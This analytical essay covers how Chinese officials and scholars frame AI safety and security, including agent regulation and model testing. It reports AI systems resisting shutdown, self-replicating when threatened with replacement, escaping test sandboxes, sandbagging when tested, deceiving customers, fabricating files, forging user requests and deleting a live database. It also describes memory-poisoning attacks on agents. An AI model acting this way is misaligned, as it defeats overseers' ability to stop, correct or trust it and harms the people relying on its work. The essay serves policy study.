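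AI's place on the list became more important in July 2024, when the Party's leaders called for AI anquan supervision in the national security part of a long decision on reform. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to AI Safety in China, this was the first time the government had spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. The session was probably not mainly about the most advanced models, since the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an expert on computer vision who has rarely discussed large models in public.

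A month later the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era", 2025). It puts political security first among the doctrine's requirements and calls the security of the people the doctrine's purpose. The chapter on the achievements of security work also lists protecting the Party's rule and the socialist system first. Keeping "emerging fields", which include AI, safe and reliable comes fifth and last. This order is consistent with regulators' decision to test chatbots for subversion before testing them for deception.

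The doctrine also sets out how development and security relate. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, explains this at length in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), an essay for Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal. He compares development and security to the two wings of one body. Development is the Party's "primary task" and national security its "number one priority", and Chen reconciles the two by arguing that neither can last without the other.

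The formula therefore gives officials no rule for cases in which development and security conflict, and they could use it to defend either promoting AI or restricting it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, depending on how leaders saw China's technology and economy. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Since early 2026, the government has pushed for AI in every industry, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

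The formula makes a general halt to AI development hard to justify, because stopping would also count as a loss of security. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates a later essay in which Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". If security is a minimum that every developer must meet, a developer who has met it is free to go faster. The formula also makes falling behind in technology a security failure, so chips become a security issue too.

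### Chen Yixin's essays

Chen's first essay to deal with AI in this way appeared in Qiushi on 15 April 2025, China's National Security Education Day. It covered terrorism, espionage, Taiwan and much else, and gave one paragraph to technology. AI was the only technology that Chen named. According to AI Safety in China, Chen made four points:

- AI is developing "explosively" and changing society more deeply than earlier technologies did.
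- It intensifies competition between countries, and advanced countries maliciously try to stop others from catching up.
- It could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way states govern.
- The state must assess and prevent risks so that the technology stays "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

*AI Safety in China* takes the last phrase as a sign that Chen was concerned about loss of control. That may be right, but the phrase is a common official slogan, and Chinese officials also use "controllable" to describe technology that foreigners cannot cut off. The second point, about foreign obstruction, makes that meaning at least as likely.

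A year later, in the 2026 Qiushi essay, Chen lists five uses of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran: combining intelligence, assisting decisions, identifying targets, supporting operations and shaping what people believe. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) concludes that the conflict badly alarmed Beijing.

Chen then wrote an essay on AI for CAC's magazine, *China Internet and Information*. It came out on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0 of its risk framework. The finance portal JRJ reprinted the passage describing six threats.

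| Threat | What Chen describes | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Political security** | Deepfakes, generated articles and automated accounts that spread rumours cheaply and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| **Cyberattack** | AI that finds flaws in bulk, links them into a route of attack and carries out complex intrusions | Some countries and organisations |
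| **Spying and leaks** | AI that gathers state data, trade secrets and personal information; Chinese users who give sensitive material to foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless users |
| **Technological monopoly** | Blacklists of companies, export controls, control of standards and closed-source products | "Relevant countries", meaning mainly the United States |
| **Social governance** | Biased or unexplainable algorithms, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility and outdated laws | The technology and slow lawmaking |
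| **War** | Algorithms that improve detection, judgment and strikes | Armed forces that use AI |

Chen cites the size of the Chinese market as evidence of the first threat. By June 2026, more than 500 million people in China used AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. These figures measure how widely AI is used, but not how much of its output is hostile propaganda.

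Most of these threats involve an opponent. Only social governance is largely a matter of AI safety in the English sense, and even there Chen includes data poisoning, which is an attack. None of the six is an AI system that escapes human control, which World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, contrasts with American warnings. The essay is an unusually full account of how the security ministry sees AI. World Journal overstates its standing by calling it Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement on the subject, since Xi outranks Chen and TC260's framework is more detailed.

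Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Beijing sees AI security as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared human problem. World Journal, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Gao thinks Chen was making clear, before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI, that China would not give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

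Gao's reading fits the six threats well but is less convincing as an account of the whole government. Chen runs a counter-espionage agency, so the essay would be expected to focus on enemies. Less than two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had warned about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, which could happen without a foreign enemy. Chen also called for technical exchanges and open international rules, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

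Chen proposes mostly institutional remedies: closer coordination between departments, stricter security reviews, a platform for supervising AI security, and specific laws on AI research, development and use. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chen also wants the authorities to publish regular guides to preventing security risks. A supervision platform could help with leaks and cyberattacks, but how it would help with export controls is less clear. For those, Chen proposes more research on chips and software.

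### Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chen was worried about infrastructure before the American models existed, though by September 2026 Chen could point to particular products. In 2023 Chen wrote in the same magazine that the vulnerability of critical information infrastructure was China's "biggest hidden risk", as Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post. The essay also covered data leaks and "cognitive warfare" with AI.

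In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, which can find flaws in software and exploit them without help. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5. On 7 May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a special version for cyber defenders, which OpenAI offered only as a limited preview.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and the ordinary GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. No earlier model had completed it. A difference of one run is too small to show which model is better at this task, though GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

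A hacking model with a 20 per cent success rate would have a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. At a 30 per cent success rate, the chance would be 83 per cent. These figures do not measure the danger to Chinese infrastructure, because real defenders would probably notice some of the failed attempts and a simulated office network is not a power grid. Chen might still take an unreliable hacking model seriously because it could succeed after repeated attempts.

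The Chinese text presents Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as marking a new stage, in which finding flaws becomes an industrial process and AI is used to fight AI. Chen writes that "some countries and organisations" with such abilities endanger infrastructure, but does not accuse either company of attacking China.

Chen's concern is reasonable even if the American companies sincerely built or restricted these products to help defenders, as they would say they did. Axios writes that defenders expected a head start from Mythos, although GPT-5.5 had largely removed it within a month. Neither company sells its models in China, and a head start for American defenders offers little reassurance to a Chinese power company that runs the same software. The Chinese company benefits if an American defender finds a flaw and the supplier publishes a repair, but an intelligence agency that finds the flaw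 first may keep it secret.

### The Chinese response in 2026

In March 2026, before Mythos appeared, Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of the security company QiAnXin, told China Electronics News (2026) that companies should "use AI to counter AI" and keep their defences ahead of the risks. Qi also wanted companies to build protection into every stage of an AI product's life and to control permissions and content more strictly. QiAnXin was already trying to break into robots to find flaws in their software, cloud platforms and connections. Qi sells these services, but the advice is sensible. Chen later described AI fighting AI as part of the threat, which shows how closely attack and defence resemble each other here.

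Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the security ministry, is more worried about politics. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li argues that such breakthroughs may intensify competition between states because they give a few technology giants so much power.

The ministry also issued practical warnings. In June it warned about "AI relay stations", services that give users access to many models through one gateway, according to MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026). A relay station adds another company that can read whatever a user sends, so it falls under Chen's third threat. In September Chen mentioned OpenClaw in connection with this threat, because outsiders might take control of a user's device through it. Neither risk depends on a model as capable as Mythos, since an official who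 pastes a secret document into a foreign chatbot has leaked it even if the chatbot is bad at hacking.

China has also tested how well AI can defend computer networks. The Azerbaijani news outlet Zerkalo reports that 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in national trials. The teams searched for vulnerabilities, detected attacks, analysed security logs and looked for suspicious behaviour by AI agents. The turnout suggests interest, but Zerkalo gives no scores to show how well the teams did.

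Analysing logs is a purely defensive task, but a team that is good at finding vulnerabilities, the skill for which Mythos became famous, can either repair the flaws or exploit them. A foreign government watching the trials could therefore describe them much as Chen describes the American models. The newer task on agents treats AI as a possible intruder, whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or it has gone wrong by itself.

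Chinese models have had at least one success in this kind of work. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse the intrusion. It found the more tightly restricted American models less useful, according to The Standard. Rules that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from examining an attack, and Chinese developers use this as an argument for open-weight models. One investigation cannot show whether Chinese models would find new flaws as well as Mythos does.

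### Chips and software

The fourth threat Chen describes concerns technology that China cannot buy. Xi had raised the problem with the Politburo in April 2025. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, he acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. The aim was a *zizhu kekong* system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that China owns and controls.

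TC260's framework lists the same dependence among the inherent risks, as a supply problem. Chen also sees it as a problem of power, arguing that "relevant countries" use their lead in theory, models and computing to keep others behind, and justify this as "safeguarding national security". Chen wants more research on chips, development frameworks and applications, along with shared pools of data and a network that sends computing work from eastern China to data centres in the west of the country.

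If defenders increasingly rely on AI to find software flaws before attackers do, the side with more computing power can search more code. US export controls on chips could then weaken China's cyber defences, even if American officials only meant to slow its military or its AI industry. Chen does not make this argument, but it is probably the best case for treating chips as part of AI security and not only as industrial policy.

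Self-reliance has its own security risks. A Chinese chip or software framework can contain flaws like any other, and fewer people may have examined it. Buying from a domestic supplier protects against an embargo and perhaps against a foreign back door, but the product still needs testing.

### Scholars who test the framing

Weng, who warned of an AI Chernobyl, applies the doctrine's worst-case planning to accidents. Weng thinks ordinary risk management has two stages, in which officials watch a danger develop and then choose measures to limit the harm. Weng adds an earlier stage, in which officials should examine the AI system that might cause the danger and the people responsible, and a later one, in which they should track how the damage affects later generations.

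The safety threshold is the point beyond which people can no longer control a particular system. Weng argues that a fixed threshold will be too strict at first or too loose later, so engineers should adjust it based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and its past failures, and explain each change to outside reviewers.

For the worst case, Weng wants every critical AI system to have a physical cut-off that works like a circuit breaker and does not depend on the system's own software. Cities would keep a simple offline program that can run water and electricity if the main AI fails. Weng would also require monthly audits of models that write code, and require robot makers to pay a deposit in proportion to the damage their robots could do. A country that detected an extreme danger could freeze certain functions of similar systems around the world until someone had checked them.

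The monthly audit is now too broad, because nearly every leading model writes code and the audit would cover most of the industry. Weng also asks designers to treat the worst case as certain to happen, which discourages complacency but gives them no way to decide how much protection is enough. The global freeze is politically difficult because it would let one government switch off another's AI, which is close to what Chen fears from foreign control of technology. The physical cut-off and the offline program are much better proposals, because they would be useful to a city whether an enemy or a programming error had caused the failure.

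Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University object to the framing itself. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) ("Escaping the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), they respond to people who compare AI with nuclear weapons, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the UN secretary-general António Guterres, who in 2023 called for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

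Su and Jia find that the comparison fails in several ways:

- **Spread:** Nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has a few definite uses. AI depends heavily on open research, and its value comes from spreading into many uses, so it is more like solar power.
- **Knowledge of the risk:** A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but not who has the material. With AI, nobody can say in advance what all the dangers are, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance".
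- **Control:** Inspectors can track uranium, plutonium and large facilities. Algorithms and data are much harder to track.
- **Politics:** The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other. China and the United States depend on each other's economies, and many other countries and companies matter too.

Su and Jia also point out that AI and nuclear weapons need not be alike just because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. They think the comparison encourages governments to treat AI as a security matter, which leads to secrecy, takes money from other technologies and can start the arms race that people fear. They propose comparing AI with electricity or food safety instead, and want scholars to "de-securitise" it.

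Their example of a policy built on the analogy is the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. They argue that such blockades push rivals to develop their own technology, and that DeepSeek's open models show how little blockades achieve. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but other chip controls remained.

This is the weakest part of their case. Algorithms spread easily, but advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, which makes them somewhat like uranium. If export controls had little effect, it would be hard to explain why Xi and Chen give them so much attention. The controls might strengthen China's chip industry later and still hurt China now.

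Mythos gives some support to each side. Anthropic could limit who used the model, which is closer to nuclear secrecy than Su and Jia's account of AI suggests. But a second company nearly matched it within weeks, and inspectors could not have prevented that by guarding a stockpile.

Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, takes the opposite view from Su and Jia. In a February 2025 essay described by AI Safety in China, Lu argued that governments should put existential risk from AI on their national security agendas. Lu worries about automated cyberattacks and about unexplainable AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Su and Jia fear that the security label will turn a shared problem into a contest, while Lu thinks it would make governments take the problem seriously and that China and the United States could still cooperate on it. Part of the disagreement is over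 which threat the word "security" refers to.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that Chinese AI is a serious and growing threat to American national security. It points to at least seven capable Chinese developers, their low prices and their freely available models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, complains in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) that Washington treats AI competition more as a matter of national security than of innovation, whether or not its beliefs about China are fully substantiated.

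Su and Jia go further and accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison to win support at home for a tougher policy. Some politicians probably do, but that doesn't make the comparison wrong, and American officials have the same reason to worry about Chinese models that can hack as Chen has to worry about Mythos. Chinese officials also restrict foreign technology on security grounds, and Chen's warning against foreign AI products closely resembles American warnings against Chinese ones.

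Chinese and foreign scholars have had more success with threats that come from neither government. In February 2026 Tsinghua CISS held discussions with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, and then published essays on the subject by six Chinese scholars. Xiao's essay covers both the risk and disagreements over it, so there is still no common assessment.

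## Agents, loss of control and open models

Chen Yixin's list of six threats does not include an AI system escaping human control. But CAC and two other agencies had named loss of control as a risk in a policy on agents before his September essay came out. The safety and security agendas overlap on agents because a break-in and an agent's own mistake can do the same damage. A company usually has to stop that damage before it knows which one caused it.

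### The May 2026 policy

On 8 May 2026, CAC issued "implementation opinions" on agents jointly with MIIT and the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. Their purpose is largely economic. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of the "AI plus" campaign to bring AI into every industry. The campaign aims for agents, AI-equipped devices and similar products to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027, according to CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). In the same Q&A, a CAC official says that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and behavioural loss of control.

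The Standard translates the policy's own phrase as "operational loss of control", which can include fairly minor failures. An agent that deletes a folder without being asked is out of control in this sense, even if its owner switches it off a second later. Li Qiang's definition of *shikong* would cover both this agent and a machine that nobody can stop, so not every official use of the word should be counted as concern about human survival.

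According to The Standard, the policy requires developers to improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Developers should also guard against data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Users should learn what an agent has decided on its own and be able to make the final decision.

"Requires" may be too strong a word for the opinions' passage on discovering and blocking bad behaviour. In a translation that Sinocism, a newsletter on China, made with Claude and then edited, the passage appears under technical foundations, as an aim for the tools that developers use to build agents. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* ("Risk Prevention and Compliance for AI Agents under the New Agent Rules, Part 1"), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, also calls the opinions a policy document that shows where regulation is heading.

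The same passage calls for detectors of adversarial examples and of abnormal behaviour. Adversarial examples come only from attackers, but abnormal behaviour can have any cause. If a payroll agent starts reading medical records, a monitor can flag this without knowing the cause. This is probably the main reason Chinese officials can easily cover both safety and security in one sentence about agents.

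Binding rules will probably follow, since the three agencies support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security, and the standards administration has ordered a general one on basic anquan requirements for agent applications. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that a mandatory standard on agents would be the world's first. It would also have more force than the chatbot standard, which is formally only recommended. The word "applications" in the new standard's title suggests that the drafters will regulate the agents people deploy more than the training of the underlying models. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* says that sensitive sectors may also face extra testing and product recalls.

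Companies have started to make their own rules, which the policy encourages. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, launched a voluntary pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, People's Daily Online reported. The pact covers both trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them.

### Managing agents like employees

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework has an appendix on agents, titled in English "Agentic AI risk management framework". OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person has to approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and clean up any processes still running. China already has a standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and the appendix extends this kind of management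 to an agent's whole life.

Most of this is ordinary access control, which security engineers have long applied to staff and software accounts. Its advantage is that it works whatever the cause of the problem. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whether a stranger has hijacked the agent or the agent has misread its instructions. The rule on retiring agents is also useful, since a forgotten agent with a valid password could keep acting for years.

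The comparison with staff also shows a weakness of permissions, which is that they don't establish whether an agent is honest. An employer limits a cashier's keys but also wants to know whether the cashier is honest, because a dishonest cashier can steal without opening any door that should stay locked.

### One refund, two causes

Mondaq's lawyers describe a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but also issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. A retailer using several such agents could find that they had refunded 300 customers who were owed nothing.

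An attacker may be responsible. In another of the lawyers' examples, someone plants a false refund policy in a memory that several agents share, and the agents follow it. It is also possible that nobody interfered, and that the agents, which the retailer had told to settle complaints quickly, found that refunds were the fastest way to do so. The second part of the Mondaq article recommends testing for this before launch, and uses the term "specification gaming" (规范博弈) for an agent getting round its restrictions to complete a vaguely worded task.

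| | An attacker planted a false policy | The agents found a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Place in Framework 3.0** | Data poisoning; contaminated memory | Unexpected model behaviour; faulty planning |
| **Precaution before launch** | Protect the shared memory and check what enters it | Set a clear goal and test for shortcuts |
| **Type of incident under the emergency guidelines** | Data security | None that fits well |
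| **What the company may have to answer for** | Poor data management, weak security, losses to others | Excessive permissions, no approval step, losses to others |
| **Repair** | Clean the memory and close the way in | Change the goal, the permissions or the model |

The liabilities come from existing law on contracts, torts, data and consumer protection. The precautions are mostly guidance so far, but a company that skipped them would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

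Some precautions would help in both cases. The lawyers put automatic payments in the highest of their four risk grades, and they want each payment to be authorised a second time or made by a person. A clerk checking each refund would probably have noticed something odd by the tenth. But the lawyers warn that people get used to clicking "approve", so they recommend regular audits of whether human approval works.

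Once the emergency is over, the right fix depends on the cause. Cleaning the shared memory won't keep the refunds from starting again if the agents had found a shortcut themselves, and neither will retraining the model if an attacker can still write to the memory. The agents' payment records may look identical in both cases, so investigators need to know what each agent read and when its memory changed.

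Real incidents have been caused both by attackers and by agents' own behavior, according to The Paper's *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (2026) ("Agents 'Jailbreak': How to Prevent the Risks?"). In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running on Claude deleted a software company's live database and its backups, and the data later had to be restored. The Paper also describes research showing that malicious code submissions can induce agents to leak passwords. Li Zhongrui, of the security research group DARKNAVY, said that in some recent incidents nobody gave an order to attack, and the model cheated to finish a task or get a higher score. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, considers the rarest cases the most dangerous, those in which an agent does something unrelated to the user's task.

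### Loss of control as an official concern

In the first boxed case in version 3.0, SAC/TC260 summarises industry reports to support the item on unexpected model behaviour, without naming any developers. According to these reports, some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and interfered with shutdown mechanisms. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

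It concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable. Unreliable tests are an awkward problem for Chinese regulators, who depend heavily on testing. CAC decides whether to accept a chatbot partly by its answers to a few thousand questions. The box contains no evidence that any chatbot has behaved well for those questions and differently afterwards, but a model that can recognise a test could in principle do this.

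The second box covers agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. SAC/TC260 traces the danger to poor constraints on the model's behaviour, poor isolation and poor monitoring. The last two are plainly security failings. The Paper reports that some of the year's escapes happened partly because testers had left an internet connection open by mistake. Better isolation would have prevented many of these incidents, but poor isolation does not explain why a model with an ordinary task attacked a stranger's computers when it got the chance.

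On 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0 came out, Wang Lihong, the CAC official, had asked for particular vigilance about the same behaviour. The close match suggests that the regulator and the standards writers were reacting to the same events of the summer. People from the industrial side of government were already worried in July, when Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, told a security conference that agents had widened the risk from "technical faults" to "decisions out of control", according to Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) ("Building a Strong Line of Defence for Agents"). His remedies combined the two fields: research on explaining algorithms, stricter management of high-risk agents and clear responsibility at each stage.

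The strongest official language came in November, in a Qiushi essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi also publishes Chen's essays on national security, so Party officials have now read about threats to national security and loss of control over AI in the same journal. The November essay doesn't require companies to do anything, but it probably makes it easier for cautious officials to raise the subject.

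The emergency guidelines that TC260 published in September 2025 are closely modelled on China's procedures for cybersecurity incidents, according to AI Safety in China. Their three categories have no clear place for a model that disobeys or hides its abilities. A model that breaks into somebody else's system has carried out a cyberattack, but it also fits poorly because the guidelines' examples are attacks on AI services rather than attacks by them.

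Under the guidelines, companies should also monitor inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, run drills, and have a team ready to suspend a service. That team could respond to a model that disobeys instructions as well as to a leak, so TC260 could close much of the gap by adding a fourth type of incident to the guidelines.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese models have shown much of the behaviour that worries officials. The AZB reports that Reuters reviewed more than 200 papers and technical documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents built on leading Chinese models were deceptive or evasive.

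In the best-known Chinese experiment, reported in March 2025, Fudan University researchers tested an AI system running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. After receiving information that it might be replaced, the system copied itself to another computing environment. The researchers also saw attempts to work out how to avoid a shutdown. But the system didn't escape onto the wider internet, and the experiments didn't show that people couldn't have stopped it.

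Shanghai AI Laboratory's study of 21 models, more than half of which showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, was more systematic. It used two situations. In one, a surge in demand gave an agent a reason to copy itself so that it could monitor the load better. In the other, someone was reducing the computing resources the agent ran on. AI Safety in China describes how the researchers divided replication into four stages:

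1. The agent recognises that its situation calls for action.
2. It forms an intention to copy itself.
3. It succeeds in making a copy.
4. It checks that the copy has achieved its purpose.

This design is better than simply counting copies, because a model that tries to replicate but can't needs different treatment from one that can but doesn't try.

These results do not prove that the agents have a survival instinct, because both groups of researchers created situations in which copying was arguably sensible. A human administrator facing a surge in demand might also start a second copy of a program. The results still give some reason for concern, since busy servers and shrinking budgets are common in real companies. The important question for an operator is whether the agent had permission, and a sensible motive does little to make the failures that the laboratory counts as uncontrolled less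 worrying.

Deception is easier to provoke than self-replication. In one simulated business tender, agents competing for a fictional customer's contract made false claims in 88 per cent of sessions with both Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, and in 84 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. That rise must refer to a different measure or a lower starting rate, because adding 20 points to any of these figures would exceed 100 per cent. American models in the experiment behaved similarly. The study would need a human comparison to show whether the agents were more deceptive than salespeople.

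Researchers tested 11 Chinese and American agents with broken tools and missing files. Some guessed answers, simulated results or fabricated files. Hallucination doesn't account for this, because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

Two Chinese developers have also reported incidents that nobody staged. The team behind ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, found that it had made an unexpected connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and there was no sign that the agent had established itself on the other machine. In September 2026, DeepSeek said that agents in its training system had tried to get answers through unintended channels, and that some had tried to forge requests from users. The company tightened access controls. These reports are better evidence than the experiments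 of what happens in ordinary work, although two incidents cannot show how often it happens. Concordia AI's monitoring platform could help if it keeps applying the same tests to new models, because most of the published studies are one-time tests of models that developers have since replaced.

### Open-weight models

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model in the Fudan experiment, is open-weight, so Alibaba can't take back copies that others have downloaded. People disagree about whether this matters, and both sides cite security.

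Chinese developers argue that open-weight models help defenders, who can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. A hospital can investigate a break-in without sending patients' records to another company. The best evidence for this so far is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. An open-weight model also keeps working if a foreign supplier cuts off a service, which appeals to a government that treats export controls as an anquan risk.

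Access to a model's weights allows only limited inspection, however. Engineers can often find a back door in a program by reading its source code, but nobody can read a language model's aims from its billions of parameters. Researchers who have the weights can test the model far more thoroughly and look for patterns inside it, but as TC260 itself writes, the reasoning of deep-learning systems is opaque.

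The argument against open weights rests on the two weaknesses in TC260's framework, removable safeguards and copies that the developer cannot repair. If the developer of a closed model finds a dangerous fault, it can update the model for all its customers within a day. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Product recalls, which sensitive sectors may face, would have the same problem. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a medical agent, but copies of the open-weight model inside it would remain on thousands of other computers.

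In August 2026, researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Standard mentions this among the dangers of open-weight models, but it is weak evidence against openness in particular, because closed American models did similar things that year. Openness does change the response, since a warning may be the only remedy left when people can download a model in any country. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wants direct channels through which Chinese and American companies and researchers can share safety information. These would be especially useful for open models.

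Chinese researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. AI Safety in China describes a method from South China University of Technology called Self-Degraded Defense. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, but further training can undo the refusals. With this method, they teach it to give harmless, irrelevant answers instead, such as instructions for making coffee in response to a question about bombs. If somebody trains the model to be harmful, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and becomes useless to the attacker.

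Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua have tried removing knowledge from models. Earlier methods mostly suppress what a model knows, and more training can bring it back. Their method erases the information from the model's internal representations with a projection, an irreversible mathematical operation. They tested it on school science subjects and on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where it did better than the alternatives.

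Both ideas are promising, but they protect only models that developers release with them. Anyone can keep using an older, unprotected model. Erasing knowledge also doesn't stop a user from giving the model a textbook on the subject.

Chinese law covers very little of this. Several of China's leading AI lawyers, writing in Science with colleagues from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that Chinese rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt research and the open release of models. They acknowledged that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with the most advanced ones, a notable position for a DeepSeek employee to sign. Filing, CAC's strongest tool, still applies to chatbots but not to downloadable models.

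### Models with the wrong aims

Security measures worked well against ROME, because mining cryptocurrency needs access that an agent shouldn't have. They would have done much less about the agents in the simulated tender. An agent that lies in a bid has a valid identity, uses only the tools it is supposed to use and sends the document to the right customer. Least privilege doesn't prevent the lie, and a log will record it as normal business because nobody has attacked the system.

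Human approval is a weak defence here too. The agents that fabricated files gave people false grounds for approval, and a manager who sees a plausible report of a finished task has little reason to open the files. A model that behaves well only in tests also gives people false grounds for approval. Both faults lie in what training has taught the model to pursue, so someone has to examine that to find them.

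Some Chinese programmes do work on this, mainly in universities and at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. He also wants developers to "make safe AI" from the start rather than add safety afterwards. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is sceptical about how far the laboratory's methods match the slogan. The main example, SafeWork-R1, was trained first on written examples of reasoning and then with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically. Logogram sees no obvious fundamental difference between this and the usual way of training advanced models.

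That criticism seems fair, and DeepSeek's incident makes it more serious. Training that rewards correct answers also rewards an agent for getting them by cheating, unless somebody notices. The laboratory's broader plan for trustworthy AI includes supervising systems more capable than their supervisors and reading a model's internal workings. Both would help, but Logogram points out that they are research goals, not finished techniques. The same could be said of plans in other countries.

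In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), the Fudan philosophers Yang, Chen and colleagues propose "intelligent contracts" between people and superintelligent machines. Software would monitor for ethical friction, suspend any conflict and refer it to people to decide. This keeps the final decision with humans, as official policy requires. But it works only if the friction is visible, and a model that conceals its aims would produce no visible friction until it was too late for a contract to help.

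Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, doubts that full control is possible. Zhang has argued that people who want intelligent machines must give them some freedom and initiative, and so cannot expect complete obedience. Zhang has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI protection. The argument is hard to reconcile with TC260's principle that AI should always remain under human control.

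Little of this research has become an obligation for companies. They have to show CAC that a chatbot refuses to answer forbidden questions, and they may soon have to show that an agent stays within its permissions. CAICT's frontier tests include deception, but no company has to pass them. The drafters of the agent standard could change that fairly easily by requiring developers to test whether an agent reports its own failures honestly. The experiment with broken tools and missing files is easy to repeat and would be useful to the retailer with 300 unexplained refunds.

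## Whether China's agenda matches AI safety elsewhere

Foreign observers disagree about how closely China's work on anquan resembles AI safety work in other countries. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think the two have moved closer together. They cite the passages on weapons and loss of control in version 2.0 of TC260's framework as evidence that concern about catastrophe has entered Chinese policy. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also considered the discussion of extreme risks one of that version's most important updates. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) finds a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States.

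Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied in 2025 that the shared vocabulary is misleading because China's first priority is political control. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to The Standard.

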